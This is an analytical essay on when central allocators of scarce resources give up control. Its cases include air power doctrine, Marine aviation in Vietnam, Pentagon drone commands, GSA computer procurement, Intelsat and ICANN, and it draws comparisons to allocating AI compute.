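In July 1943 the US War Department published a manual, FM 100-20, based on experience in Africa. It described land and air power as equals, neither "an auxiliary of the other", and put aircraft under an air commander who answered to the commander of the whole theatre. The air commander's priorities were, in order, to defeat the enemy's air force, to cut off enemy supplies and reinforcements, and to attack targets close to friendly troops. Theatre commanders weren't to attach aircraft to ground units unless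 those units were fighting independently or were isolated by distance or poor communications.

The exception for isolated units follows the same logic as the worked example, since a central commander who can't receive requests in time can do little to help. But the campaign is weaker evidence for the general rule than the manual suggests. By the spring of 1943 the Allies had more aircraft and drier airfields than in the winter, and the Germans were running short of supplies, so the Allies would probably have done better in the air under either system. Also, airmen who wanted independence from the Army wrote the manual and published it without the agreement of the Army's ground forces.

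Commanders applied the doctrine less strictly in France in 1944. The Americans paired a group of fighter-bombers with each field army, and the two headquarters worked side by side. From July, some pilots rode in tanks with radios to direct the aircraft overhead. An air officer still controlled the aircraft and could move them to another army in a crisis, but each army normally worked with people it knew.

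### Marine aircraft in Vietnam, 1968

US Marines land from ships with little heavy artillery, so they rely on their own aircraft. In early 1968 the Marines controlled their aircraft in the northern provinces of South Vietnam and offered the Air Force whatever sorties they didn't need. Then North Vietnamese troops besieged the Marine base at Khe Sanh, and the US Army moved large units into the same provinces. General William Westmoreland, the US commander in Vietnam, doubted that Army units were getting enough support from Marine aircraft.

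On 8 March he gave General William Momyer, the senior Air Force officer in Vietnam, "mission direction" over the Marines' strike and reconnaissance aircraft, which meant that Momyer would decide where they flew. The Marines still owned and maintained the aircraft, supplied the pilots, and kept control of their helicopters.

The Marines and the Air Force measured response times differently. The Marines said a unit now had to request a planned strike 36 to 50 hours in advance, because the request went through several headquarters to Saigon and came back as part of a daily order. The Air Force cited urgent requests, for which it said aircraft diverted in flight typically arrived in 15 to 20 minutes and aircraft waiting on the ground in 35 to 40.

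Both could be right. An ambushed platoon needs support within minutes, and a system that can divert any aircraft in the region should provide it. But an officer planning an attack two days ahead may not yet know which hill he will need bombed. Diverting aircraft also makes planned strikes less reliable, because each diverted aircraft leaves another unit without the support it expected.

The Joint Chiefs of Staff, who head the services, couldn't agree on the arrangement, and in May the deputy defence secretary, Paul Nitze, let it stand. But at the end of that month, Westmoreland's headquarters began to assign about 70% of planned strike sorties in weekly blocks, which the Marines could schedule for their own units. The other 30% stayed in the daily order. This gave the Marines back a quota and left the centre with a reserve it could move. Urgent needs could still override the quota, and Momyer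 kept his formal authority.

American aircraft dropped an enormous amount of explosives around Khe Sanh, and the Marines held the base. But the single manager began directing Marine aircraft only in late March, about two months into the siege and a couple of weeks before it ended, so the siege can't show whether the system worked.

In 1986 the services agreed on a rule close to the Marines' position. The Marine commander keeps operational control of his aircraft but gives the joint commander sorties for air defence and for long-range attack and reconnaissance, plus any others his troops don't need. The joint commander can still overrule him. The weakness is that the Marines decide how many sorties they need, and they have the same reason to exaggerate as a team asking for AI chips.

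### The Air Force's bid for larger drones, 2007

By 2007 the US Army, Navy, Marines and Air Force were all buying drones for Iraq and Afghanistan. That March General T. Michael Moseley, the Air Force's chief of staff, asked the Defense Department to make his service the "executive agent" for all drones that flew above 3,500 feet. The Air Force would then have managed developing and buying them for every service.

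In its bid, the Air Force argued partly that it was wasteful to run separate programmes for its Predator and the Army's Sky Warrior, which were similar and came from the same manufacturer. It also argued that scarce drones should serve whoever in the theatre needed them most. Its Predators stayed in the war zone while crews in the United States flew them by satellite, whereas the Army planned to assign drones to divisions, which would take them home at the end of a tour. Lieutenant General David Deptula, then head of Air Force intelligence and reconnaissance, was one of the bid's main advocates.

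The other services feared that whoever bought the drones would end up controlling their missions. In September 2007 Deputy Defense Secretary Gordon England refused the request. He set up a task force to coordinate drone programmes across the services and told the Army and Air Force to combine their purchases of the Predator and the Sky Warrior. They never fully did, and the Air Force turned to a larger drone, the Reaper, while the Army developed the Sky Warrior into the Gray Eagle.

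In Iraq the Army had meanwhile formed Task Force ODIN, which took orders from ground commanders and combined drones, crewed aircraft and analysts to find people planting roadside bombs. The Army credited it with killing more than 3,000 insurgents in about a year, though attacks in Iraq also fell because more American troops arrived and many Sunni tribes changed sides. The unit is an example of a claimant building its own capability because it couldn't rely on getting enough from the central stock. Robert Gates, the defence secretary, had similar trouble getting the services to send more drones and other surveillance aircraft to the wars, which he said in 2008 had been "like pulling teeth".

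The Army later rejected centralisation in its own ranks too. In 2024 Representative Rob Wittman proposed a separate drone corps, a branch like artillery or intelligence, to develop drone expertise. General Randy George, the Army's chief of staff, answered that he wanted drones "resident in every formation, at every echelon", according to Task & Purpose's *Congress wants an Army drone corps but Army leaders aren’t interested*. Under Secretary Gabe Camarillo added that a new branch wouldn't help the Army buy anything faster.

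### Two plans for a drone command

Congress and the Pentagon are considering a single command for the drones and robots of all the military services. These are physical machines, unlike the software agents that companies run in data centres.

A combatant command is a headquarters that directs forces from several services, either in one region or for one kind of task. The United States has 11, and the newest is Space Command, created in 2019, according to The Straits Times' *Pentagon creates ‘Autowarcom’ to expand AI and drone capabilities*. On 11 June 2026 the Senate Armed Services Committee voted 18 to 9 for a defence policy bill that would let the Pentagon create another, the Robotic and Autonomous Systems Combatant Command (RASCOM), led by a four-star general or admiral. Inside Unmanned Systems' *Senate Panel Would Authorize New Four-Star Command for Autonomous Systems* notes that the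 provision doesn't require the Pentagon to create it.

The committee's staff described RASCOM as partly temporary. In DefenseScoop's *Senate pushes DOD to create new combatant command for unmanned systems* (2026), one staffer said the Pentagon had long debated whether drones needed some centralisation early on before returning to the services. RASCOM would hand "force generation", the work of preparing units and equipment for combat, back to the services "sometime in the future". The staffer gave no date for the handover and no test of whether the services were ready.

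Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced a similar body, the Autonomous Warfare Command, in a speech on 30 September. Three months earlier, he had put several drone organisations under a single manager (Military Times, 2026, *Hegseth announces new four-star command for autonomous warfare*). They included the Defense Innovation Unit, which buys commercial technology, and the Defense Autonomous Warfare Group, the successor to a drone programme called Replicator. A memo issued after the speech says the new command will have its own personnel, budget, powers to buy equipment, and career paths, according to Ryan (2026), a retired Australian general. Hegseth said in October that each service will also set up a component of the command (Myers and Tucker, 2026, *Hegseth, service secretaries discuss ‘generational change’ of Autonomous Warfare Command*).

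Project Agincourt is to spend a year on preparation. Hegseth put Owen West, the director of the Defense Innovation Unit, and Max Strasiser, a senior enlisted Navy SEAL, in charge. They will test what Hegseth calls "warfighting acquisition", in which soldiers work directly with engineers and companies, and successful designs get money quickly. Military Times reports that they will use realistic exercises, and combat where possible, to decide which designs to expand.

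### The case for a single command

Senator Roger Wicker, who chairs the Armed Services Committee, argues in *Wicker Helping Military Embrace 21st Century Warfare* (Wicker, 2026) that RASCOM would set common ways of using drones and help the services' machines work together. He says it would also offer drone specialists a career instead of a temporary assignment.

Wicker's main example is a rescue in June, when two crewmen from an Army helicopter were in the water in the Strait of Hormuz. Within two hours a Navy unit, Task Force 59, had sent out an uncrewed speedboat, which found them. The rescue shows how useful such boats can be, but the Navy managed it without a separate command, working alongside Army and Air Force teams. The example would support RASCOM better if Task Force 59 had lost its trained people to other assignments before the rescue. Wicker also has a local interest in the boat.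 He writes that its maker, Saronic, is expanding in Mississippi, his home state.

Replicator is stronger evidence. The programme was meant to deliver many cheap drones quickly, but technical and purchasing problems delayed it, and the Pentagon ended it in 2025. According to a Senate staffer in DefenseScoop's article, it was buying drones without a coherent way to turn them into units that commanders could use. This suggests someone should be responsible for drones from purchase to deployment, though an office with a good budget and a clear mandate might be enough.

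Hegseth gave speed as his reason, saying in his speech that "the pace of war is changing faster than the process to support it." He cited Ukraine, which has had a separate military branch for drones since 2024. *U.S. creates new Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) reports that he thinks Ukraine shows the need for a system built to adapt, more than the value of any one kind of drone. He wants to move "decisions and dollars" closer to front-line units.

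That aim conflicts somewhat with creating a new headquarters, but the two can fit together if the centre supplies the money and the units choose what to buy. Ukraine already does something like this. Its drone units earn points for confirmed hits and spend them on equipment in an online market. Because results determine each unit's budget, this internal market rewards units that use drones well, but it also favours whatever is easy to count. A unit that spends a week on useful reconnaissance may earn less than one that hits many trucks. The Senate proposal would also let RASCOM buy drones from commercial marketplaces, but the command would do the buying rather than the units.

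### Buying drones and flying them

Much of the criticism is about the command's role in battle. Mark Cancian, of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, accepts a central body that develops drones and gives them to the services. He suggests one like the Missile Defense Agency, with a large budget and a three-star head. But he thinks it would be "a very bad idea" for the command to operate every service's drones, because drone crews have to coordinate closely with the troops around them. The Daily Beast's *Pentagon Insiders Call BS on Hegseth’s Big Project* repeats these comments from the military news site Defense One.

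Purchasing and operation have been in different hands before:

| Arrangement | Who buys the machines | Who directs them in operations |
|---|---|---|
| British ship-based aircraft, 1924 to 1939 | The Air Ministry, with naval money | The navy, at sea |
| Marine strike aircraft in Vietnam, from March 1968 | The Navy and Marines | An Air Force general |
| RASCOM, as Wicker describes it | The services, with some purchases by the command | Mainly the regional commands |
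| Autonomous Warfare Command, as Hegseth describes it | Mainly the new command | The regional commands, with its support |
| Cancian's preference | A central agency | The services' operating forces |

Central purchasing can save money because several services can share the cost of developing one design. Suppose four services each need 10,000 small drones, and each design costs $200 million to develop. Development would cost $20,000 per drone with four separate designs, but $5,000 with one shared design. This works only if the shared design suits every service. A drone that has to survive salt water on a ship and also fit in an infantryman's pack may cost more or do both jobs badly. The F-35 fighter was supposed to be a largely common design for three services, but its three versions ended up sharing far fewer parts than planned.

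Delay does less harm to a central buyer than to a central operator, because the buyer doesn't have to answer every urgent call from the battlefield, but it still matters. Ryan quotes a September remark by Robert Brovdi, who commands Ukraine's drone branch, that better drones may appear before an order for the previous type is complete. A buyer with one big contract could fill the warehouses of four services with outdated drones at once.

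The supporters say they don't want a central operator either. Wicker writes that RASCOM would mainly support the regional commands rather than serve as a standalone fighting force. The September memo gives Hegseth's command the same role. Wicker compares RASCOM to Special Operations Command, which Congress ordered in 1986. That command buys specialised equipment with its own budget and trains its people, but regional commanders direct most of their missions.

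The Senate bill is less clear. Section 917 gives RASCOM's commander authority over "all functions" that involve drones and robots. These include using them in operations "through other combatant commands", as quoted in the Air & Space Forces Association's *Letter on Robotic and Autonomous Command NDAA Provision* (2026). The word "through" suggests that regional commanders would run operations. But an ambitious RASCOM commander could read "all functions" as permission to set conditions on how regional commanders use the drones. A regional commander shouldn't have to find out which reading applies during an emergency.

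The association, which supports the Air Force, also opposes central development. It thinks the people who build crewed aircraft should develop the drones that will fly beside them, and likewise for submarines and armoured vehicles. Its letter quotes Deptula, now retired and head of the Mitchell Institute for Aerospace Studies, who warns that a command for one kind of technology would create a gap between the drones and the officers responsible for the fight.

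Deptula argued for central management of larger drones in 2007. That position and his later one, even if they seem opposed, would both leave drones under the commanders who direct other aircraft in a theatre, usually Air Force officers. His institute also receives money from weapons contractors, according to the foreign-policy magazine Responsible Statecraft.

Others interviewed for that article think drones are becoming too ordinary for a command of their own. Brandon Carr of the Quincy Institute expects many robotic systems to become part of a soldier's personal equipment, and wants the services to give them to the smallest units. This is a good objection to central control of cheap quadcopters, which an army can buy by the hundred thousand. It is weaker for large drones that cost tens of millions of dollars, because few units could have their own. A command for everything "autonomous"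 would cover both, although who should control a machine probably depends more on its cost and scarcity than on whether it has a pilot.

Jennifer Kavanagh of Defense Priorities, a think tank that favours military restraint, says a new command would duplicate work and leadership the Pentagon already has. Justin Logan of the Cato Institute points out that Hegseth wants to cut the number of four-star generals by 20%. Logan also expects the command to act as "a sales team for robotics and autonomous systems". Both were criticising the Senate's proposal, before Hegseth announced his own. Hegseth's command would be the Pentagon's main buyer of autonomous technology, so Logan's worry may apply even more to it. If its budget and promotions depend on drones, its officers will have little reason to recommend a missile or crewed aircraft, even when it would do the job better.

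### Money and permission from Congress

The Defense Autonomous Warfare Group had a budget of $225 million when the Pentagon set it up in 2025. For fiscal year 2027, the Pentagon asked for $54.6 billion for it, more than the $52.8 billion requested for the whole Marine Corps, according to The Cipher Brief's *The Pentagon’s $54 Billion Bet on Autonomous Warfare*. Hegseth has said the group will help launch the new command.

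Nearly all of that money depended on the administration's $350 billion reconciliation bill. MeriTalk's *Senate Panel Seeks to Shift Nearly $69B in Defense Funding* puts the drone money in that bill at $53.6 billion. Senate appropriators offered the group an extra $3 billion in the ordinary annual budget, less than 6% of that amount. They wrote in their *Explanatory Statement for the Department of Defense Appropriations Bill, 2027* that one-time funding wouldn't be enough to make progress in drones and other priorities.

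John Ferrari, a retired two-star general at the American Enterprise Institute, said in the autumn that the money would arrive by Christmas or not at all, because the new Congress would drop the reconciliation bill. The Daily Beast also quotes him as saying that without the money, the command would be "an interesting concept" that would make little progress. By early December the bill seemed to have reached a dead end, according to Defense Daily's *Trump Says $1.5 Trillion Defense Request ‘Cannot Be Cut’*. A Pentagon spokesperson told The Daily Beast that an earlier tax and spending law already funds the expansion of drones, but officials were still asking for the $54 billion.

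The Pentagon is going ahead anyway. On 30 November West and Strasiser set out a schedule in a one-page memo, which Vincent (2026), in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*, describes:

- By 4 December 2026, send guidance to the armed forces and tell the services to create career fields for robotics.
- By 31 December, consult Congress about the command's powers to buy equipment and its "service-like authorities".
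- By 7 January 2027, send President Trump a nominee for commander.
- By 1 October 2027, reach initial operational capability, the point at which the command can begin some of its work.

Ferrari doubts that the people at the top know how to build such a command, but he doesn't think they need to, since they can set the direction and let its commander build it. On this schedule, a commander who took over in early 2027 would have less than nine months to do it.

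Vincent writes that a new unified combatant command requires legislation, which Congress hadn't passed by the end of November. The Senate's defence policy bill stalled in July, when a motion to begin debate got 50 votes to 46, short of the 60 needed, as LegiScan's *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026) records. Negotiators from both chambers were still working on a final version in late November, according to Defense Daily's *HASC Chair Rogers Casts Doubt On ‘Right To Repair’ Reform*. Even if section 917 survives, it may not give Hegseth everything he wants, since Senate staff described only "limited" powers to buy equipment.

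According to the November memo, if Congress doesn't pass the legislation, the defence secretary "can delegate available authorities as necessary". He could move staff, put existing drone offices under one officer and let that officer approve purchases. But he can delegate only powers he already has, and he can't freely spend money that Congress has given to the services for other things. Delegation might therefore produce something close to Cancian's central buyer, but with a smaller budget than Hegseth asked for. A later secretary could also undo it without asking Congress.

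## Government computers, satellites and internet names

Unlike wartime controls, three peacetime controls over information technology had no obvious time to end. One agency oversaw the US government's computer purchases for 31 years. An international consortium ran a global satellite network for 37 years. The US government gave up its oversight of the internet's central registry 18 years after promising to.

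### One buyer for federal computers

In the 1960s the US government bought more computers than anyone else, and IBM sold more than any other company. Equipment from different makers often didn't work together, and agencies left thousands of hours of computer time unused. The Brooks Act of 1965, named after Representative Jack Brooks, gave sole authority to buy computers to the General Services Administration (GSA), which handles supplies and buildings for federal agencies. A single buyer could bargain for all agencies and find users for idle machines.

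GSA never fully became that buyer. The White House budget office opposed the idea at the 1965 hearings and still opposed it in 1975, according to the General Accounting Office (GAO), which audits the government for Congress. The budget office also rejected a common fund to pay for every agency's machines. GSA therefore let agencies do much of their own buying and decided whether to permit the larger purchases, so its power was closer to a veto than to ownership.

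Even so, GAO credited centralisation with significant savings. GAO was not neutral, because it had taken an active part when Congress considered the Act.

### Sixty to ninety days for permission

By the early 1990s an agency could usually sign a computer contract worth up to $2.5 million without asking GSA. GSA raised or lowered this limit according to the agency's record. For a larger contract, the agency sent GSA a request describing the purchase, sometimes after several layers of its own department had approved it. If GSA agreed, it issued a "delegation of procurement authority", which let the agency go ahead.

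GAO's *Information Technology* (1995), based on a survey of contracting officers, found that agencies waited 60 to 90 days for permission to sign contracts of $2.5 million or more. GSA's records showed an average of 13 days. GSA started counting only once it had judged a request acceptable for review, while GAO started when the agency's contracting office approved the request. The longer figure better measures the delay an agency experienced, but some of that delay happened inside its own department.

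Permission was a small part of the total time, since contracts of $25 million or more took an average of 669 days to award. If computers halve in price every two years (an assumption, to show the scale), equipment worth $25 million at the start costs about $13 million by the time the contract is awarded. At that rate, waiting 60 to 90 days for permission wastes 6 to 8% of the price, so GSA's review could pay for itself if it saved more than that.

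In the defence authorisation act for fiscal year 1982, Congress included the Warner Amendment, which exempted military purchases of computers for intelligence, command and control, and other critical missions from the Brooks Act. One argument for the exemption was that an air-defence warning system had failed. In testimony recorded in LegiStorm's *Increased Emphasis on Improving Procurement Practices*, GAO blamed the failure on poor planning and management, not the Brooks Act, and called new legislation premature.

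By the 1990s the Defense Department used the exemption for about half of its computer contracts. The survey compared how many days these took to award with the department's other contracts:

| Value of contract | Under the Brooks Act | Exempt |
|---|---|---|
| $25,000 to $250,000 | 155 | 156 |
| $250,000 to $2.5 million | 302 | 205 |
| $2.5 million to $25 million | 369 | 321 |
| $25 million or more | 754 | 575 |

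The largest exempt contracts took 179 days (24%) less, but GSA's approval can't account for all of that gap, which is about twice the longest typical wait for permission. Contracts between $250,000 and $2.5 million also had a 97-day gap, though most of them needed no specific permission. The exempt purchases probably differed in other ways, such as how many involved competitive bidding. Across the government, the largest contracts took 708 days with open competition and 295 when an agency dealt with only one supplier. The military comparison for the largest contracts also includes only 34 contracts.

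An exemption gives agencies a reason to describe ordinary work as exempt. The Air Force claimed an exemption for a database that tracked its supplies, but GAO's *Computer Buys* concluded that the amendment didn't cover the database.

GSA also had a conflict of interest, because a central allocator that competes with the people asking its permission can profit from refusing them. GSA sold computer services to agencies, which had to use those services unless GSA gave them a delegation. A GSA official named Howder told Federal News Network that "we of course made it as difficult as possible" to get one.

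### Small computers and the repeal of 1996

The Brooks Act suited a government that bought a few very expensive machines. Eleven years after it passed, GAO listed the complicated process for buying minicomputers, smaller machines that a single department could own, among the government's computer problems. Personal computers then became cheap enough for nearly every office. In the 1995 survey, 70% of the contracts were worth less than $250,000 each and together accounted for 1% of the money, while the largest 2% accounted for 86%. GSA could review most of the spending without reviewing small purchases, so cheap computers weakened the case for central approval of office equipment much more than for large systems.

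The most money was at risk in the big systems. Nextgov's *The Long Road to Acquisition Reform* (2009) recalls a 1994 report by Senator William Cohen, *Computer Chaos*, which argued that taxpayers hadn't got their money's worth from $200 billion of spending over the previous decade. GSA was trying to be stricter. In early 1995, GAO told Congress that GSA had suspended purchasing authority for $6.8 billion of new systems and put another $7 billion on a watch list. Stopping a bad project late still helps, but much of the money may already have been spent.

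Cohen's report proposed replacing GSA's approvals with oversight of early planning. According to Nextgov's *Computer Chaos 8 Recommendations* (2005), the report also criticised agencies' internal reviews for adding months. Abolishing GSA's role would not shorten those reviews.

The 1994 election affected the timing. Brooks, who had fought earlier attempts to weaken GSA, lost his seat, and Republicans won Congress. Route Fifty's *Without IT Service, agencies are left to their own devices* (1996) reports that this shifted the debate in favour of reducing GSA's role.

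President Bill Clinton signed the repeal in February 1996, in a law later called the Clinger-Cohen Act. Agencies no longer needed GSA's permission, and losing bidders could no longer protest to its special appeals board. The law required each major agency to appoint a chief information officer. The budget office took over central supervision. It could cut a badly performing agency's budget or take away its authority to buy, according to Route Fifty's *Will Cohen changes improve government buying IT practices* (1996). GSA kept control of the government's shared long-distance telephone contract.

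Kelman (2005), in *Are we better off now?*, judged that agencies had become clearly better at buying off-the-shelf computers and software, but that large programmes still hadn't been fixed. He had run federal procurement policy in the Clinton administration, so he had a reason to see improvement, which makes his criticism of the large programmes more convincing. The market would have made ordinary computers cheaper and easier to buy under almost any rules. The large programmes went badly with and without GSA's approval, which suggests their main problems were in planning and management.

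In December 2014 the Federal Information Technology Acquisition Reform Act restored some central control inside each agency, though it did not restore GSA's veto. It gave chief information officers at the major civilian agencies a say over technology budgets and required them to approve or review technology contracts. An office that wanted its own system now had to persuade its department's headquarters. The Defense Department was exempt from much of the law.

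### Comsat's 61 votes

In the early 1960s, satellites were too risky and expensive for most countries to launch alone. A 1962 US law created the Communications Satellite Corporation (Comsat), a private, government-regulated company, to build an international system with foreign partners. In August 1964 the United States and other countries signed two interim agreements to set up the consortium that became Intelsat.

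The agreements, printed in the UK Foreign Office's *Agreement establishing Interim Arrangements for a Global Commercial Communications Satellite System* (1966), gave each member votes in proportion to its share of the costs, initially estimated at $200 million. Comsat paid 61% and had 61 of the 100 votes. Britain had 8.4, France and West Germany 6.1 each, and Canada 3.75.

A simple majority was enough for routine matters, so Comsat could win any vote by itself as long as enough other members attended to make a quorum. The important decisions needed more. These included the type of satellite, budgets, prices, launches and contracts above $500,000. The votes in favour had to exceed those of the largest member by at least 12.5, which at the start meant

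61 + 12.5 = 73.5.

Comsat and Britain had only 69.4 votes between them, so to pass a decision they also needed France, West Germany or some combination of smaller members. The members other than Comsat had only 39 votes in total, so they couldn't pass anything without it. If the committee failed to agree within 60 days on certain decisions about the first satellites, the number of votes needed beyond Comsat's own fell from 12.5 to 8.5. Comsat and Britain were still 0.1 short of being able to pass those decisions by themselves.

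New members would reduce everyone's share, but the agreement capped the newcomers' combined share at 17%. New members alone could therefore reduce Comsat's share from 61% to no less than 50.6% (61 × 0.83), still a majority. Comsat could veto the committee's main decisions, and it also managed the network. It proposed the budgets, recommended which satellites to build and chose most of the contractors, while the committee divided satellite capacity among the ground stations.

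### The renegotiation of 1973

The other countries had accepted these terms partly because they were temporary. The committee had to recommend permanent arrangements by 1 January 1969, and the United States then had three months to call a conference. The members were to aim for a new agreement by 1 January 1970.

These dates guaranteed talks but not an agreement, because the interim rules stayed in force until new ones replaced them. The new agreement was not ready for signature until August 1971 and took effect on 12 February 1973, so Comsat kept its special position three years longer than planned.

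INTELSAT's *Agreement Relating to the International Telecommunications Satellite Organization* (1971) tied each member's ownership share to how much it used the satellites, so Comsat's share would fall as others used them more. No governor on the new board could cast more than 40% of the votes. Important decisions needed the support of either at least four governors holding two thirds of the votes, or all but three governors, however many votes they held.

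The second route ended Comsat's veto. Suppose the board had 20 governors and Comsat's governor had 40% of the votes. The other 19 would have only 60%, short of two thirds, but 17 of them could still pass a proposal over Comsat's objection. Comsat would need three allies to block it. A separate assembly gave every member state one vote on general policy. Comsat also lost its permanent role as manager, although it kept much of the technical work for six more years under a contract.

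### Private rivals and the sale of Intelsat

For about a decade after that, Intelsat had no private competitors for most international satellite services. In 1984 President Ronald Reagan allowed American companies to operate rival international systems, but US regulators at first barred them from connecting to public telephone networks, to protect Intelsat from serious economic harm. The restriction loosened gradually as Intelsat concluded that rivals offering more services wouldn't hurt it, according to GAO's *Telecommunications* (1996). PanAmSat, the first private company to attempt a global system, began launching satellites in 1988.

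A satellite company needed ground stations in the countries it served, as well as permission from Washington. Many of the telephone companies that owned Intelsat were their countries' regulators. Some countries approved ground stations only if they used Intelsat's satellites, and others charged rivals prohibitive fees. The owners of the central system could therefore protect it even after the United States, its largest member, had decided to allow competition.

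In telephone service, the main competition came from underwater fibre-optic cables. A call through a high satellite has a delay of about half a second and sometimes an echo, while a call through a cable has neither. The cables reached 37 countries in 1988 and nearly 100 by 1996. Intelsat remained strongest in transoceanic television because it had the most capacity and had ground stations in more than 136 countries.

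Rivals complained that Intelsat paid little tax and that nobody could sue it. Its own managers complained that an organisation of more than 130 governments made decisions too slowly. Both sides therefore came to favour privatisation, and Intelsat decided to privatise in 1999. The next year Congress added pressure with the ORBIT Act, which made Intelsat's American licences depend on how it privatised. On 18 July 2001 Intelsat transferred nearly all its assets to a new company in Bermuda.

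Ownership changed more slowly. The national telephone companies and other members received shares in proportion to their investment, so former members still held 86% on the day of the transfer. Comsat, by then part of the defence company Lockheed Martin, held 21.8%. The ORBIT Act required a public sale of shares to dilute these holdings, but Congress and the regulators had postponed the deadline three times by 2004, according to GAO's *Telecommunications* (2004). That August the board approved a sale to four private investors instead. A small intergovernmental body remained to make sure poorly connected countries still got service.

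Most of the companies and experts GAO interviewed thought satellite companies had found it easier to enter foreign markets over the previous decade, but few credited the ORBIT Act. They pointed instead to trade agreements and to governments selling their telephone companies, changes that were already under way when Congress acted.

### Who approved changes to the internet's root

To open a website, a computer may first need to find out which machines hold the addresses for names with that site's ending, such as .org or .uk. A small file called the root zone lists these machines for every ending, or top-level domain. The Internet Corporation for Assigned Names and Numbers (ICANN), a non-profit organisation in California, has coordinated the system since 1998. It also hands out large blocks of the numerical addresses that computers use.

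Until 2016, a change to the root zone took three steps. ICANN checked the request, the US Commerce Department's National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA) authorised it, and the company Verisign edited the root zone file. NTIA called its role procedural, but it also awarded ICANN's contract for this work, so it could threaten to give the job to someone else.

The dispute over .xxx tested how much influence this gave Washington. In June 2005 ICANN's board agreed to negotiate with ICM Registry, a company that wanted to sell names ending in .xxx to pornographic websites. In August the head of NTIA asked the board to wait, citing nearly 6,000 letters and emails of protest. Other governments also objected. The board rejected the proposal in 2006 and again in 2007.

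ICM asked for an independent review, and in 2010 a panel ruled two to one that ICANN's board hadn't applied its own policy neutrally. ICANN approved .xxx in March 2011. American officials criticised the decision, but NTIA authorised the change and the domain went live.

Washington never used its formal veto. Its 2005 letter probably mattered, because ICANN depended on the US government for its contract, but so many governments objected that the letter's effect can't be isolated. The case still gave other countries a reason to distrust the arrangement. The NCSG, which represents non-commercial users within ICANN, later argued that giving one government exclusive power over a global resource invites accusations of political bias and encourages countries to split the internet.

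### The handover of 2016

The United States said in 1998 that its role would be temporary and hoped to end it by September 2000, but it did not set firm conditions for doing so until March 2014. NTIA then asked ICANN to organise a proposal with broad support among those involved. The proposal had to support joint decision-making by companies, engineers, users and governments, keep the system secure and stable, meet the needs of the registry's users, and keep the internet open. NTIA also ruled out any proposal that would replace it with a government or an intergovernmental body.

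A monopoly that loses its overseer can end up answering to nobody. The internet scholar Milton Mueller warned, in CircleID's *US Gov Announces Intent to Transition DNS Functions* (2014), that ICANN wanted autonomy "like all organizations" and would need "countervailing forces" to keep it in check. The final plan tried to provide these by giving ICANN's community the power to reject its budget and remove its directors, and by making independent review binding, when it had been only advisory for .xxx. But the groups that make up the community must agree before they can use most of their powers.

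The first reactions in Congress were cautious. In a collection of statements published by ICANN (2014), one member insisted that the contract must not go to any government and that Congress should keep a close watch. Opposition then grew, mainly among Republicans. Congress barred NTIA from spending money in fiscal years 2015 and 2016 to give up its role, and the Commerce Department extended ICANN's contract by a year.

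Senator Ted Cruz led a last attempt to block the handover in September 2016, arguing that it would give countries such as Russia and China more power to censor the internet. The fear of foreign influence over ICANN was reasonable, but the root zone is a poor tool for censorship. It lists top-level domains such as .com, not individual pages, and governments can already block websites within their borders. Cruz failed to get a ban into that month's spending law. Four states sued, a federal judge in Texas refused to stop the handover, and the contract expired at the end of 30 September.

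### How these resources differ from compute

The root zone is a file that anyone can copy, and reading it takes nothing away from other readers, so it is not scarce in the way chips are. It needs central coordination because two machines that gave different answers for the same name would send people to different places. Two companies can run different models on separate chips without this conflict. The US government could therefore give up the registry without dividing it, whereas an allocator that gives up a pool of chips has to decide who gets them.

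Satellites resemble compute more closely because their capacity is limited. But a telephone network becomes more useful to each country as others join, which favoured one large system from the start. A chip doesn't become more useful when another company owns one, unless both chips work on the same training run. A rival to Intelsat also had to enter foreign markets one country at a time, while an AI company with enough chips can start training in a single place.

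Of the three cases, the federal computers are the most similar to AI compute as machines. It became easier to let each office run its own because an office's needs grew more slowly than the computing it could afford. Old AI chips also get cheaper, but frontier developers have responded to better chips by buying more of them. A cheap chip may be enough for a small research team, but a frontier developer still needs thousands of new ones at once.

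## How central control ends

The US government ran the railways for 26 months, but the General Services Administration (GSA) kept its authority over federal computer purchases for 31 years. Four conditions might explain why some allocators gave up power sooner or more completely than others: the shortage ended, a law set an expiry date, somebody above the allocator could overrule it, or claimants had their own capacity.

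| Case | End of the shortage | Expiry date in law | Arbiter above the allocator | Claimants with their own capacity | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| US railways, 1917–1920 | Yes | Yes, but tied to a peace treaty | Congress | No, but the companies still owned the lines | Partial |
| US metals, 1943–1945 | Yes | Yes, renewable | President and Congress | No | Full, until 1951 |
| US metals, 1951–1953 | Yes | Yes, renewable | President and Congress | No | Partial |
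| British ship-based aircraft, 1918–1939 | No | No | Cabinet | Partly, the navy owned the ships | Partial |
| British shore-based patrol aircraft, 1918–1939 | No | No | Cabinet | No | None |
| US Marine aircraft in Vietnam, 1968 | No | No | The US commander in Vietnam | Yes, the Marines owned the aircraft | Partial |
| US government computers, 1965–1996 | Yes, for small machines | No | Congress | Yes, for small machines | Partial |
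| Comsat's control of Intelsat, 1964–1973 | No | Only a date for talks | None | Very little | Partial |
| Intelsat's protected position, 1973–2001 | Yes | No | None | Yes, cables and rival satellites | Full |
| The internet's root zone, 1998–2016 | Never scarce | Only in a renewable contract | Congress | Yes, anyone could copy the file | Full |
| Google's research compute, since 2023 | No | No | Chief executive | Only by leaving | None so far |

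All five allocators whose shortage ended lost at least some of their power. So did four of the six whose shortage continued, so an allocator can lose power before the shortage ends. The two that lost nothing both had someone above them who could have intervened, which suggests that having an arbiter isn't enough to end central control. The eleven cases differ in so many other ways that we can't tell from them how much each condition matters. In the wartime cases, peace also ended the shortage and the public's patience with controls at about the same time, which makes their effects hard to separate.

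### What each condition does

When a shortage ends, claimants no longer gain much by putting up with forms and delays, so they press to be released from central control or stop submitting requests. The allocator keeps its legal power, though, and may go on reviewing requests that no longer need review. For example, GSA's case for requiring its approval of small computers had weakened years before Congress repealed the agency's veto.

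With an expiry date, supporters of central control must pass a renewal to keep it; without one, opponents must pass a repeal to end it. An evenly split legislature can do neither, so control ends if there is a date and continues if there isn't. The dates in the table rarely worked this simply. The railways were returned to their owners before the countdown to their deadline had begun, while Comsat and Washington both kept control for years past their target dates.

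An arbiter matters most to claimants who can't leave, such as a navy. The arbiter can order a transfer that the allocator would never make voluntarily, but it may not want to. In 1937 a British minister gave the navy control of ship-based aircraft but refused it the shore-based ones. The navy already owned the ships, which probably made its claim to the ship-based aircraft easier to grant.

### Exit and voice

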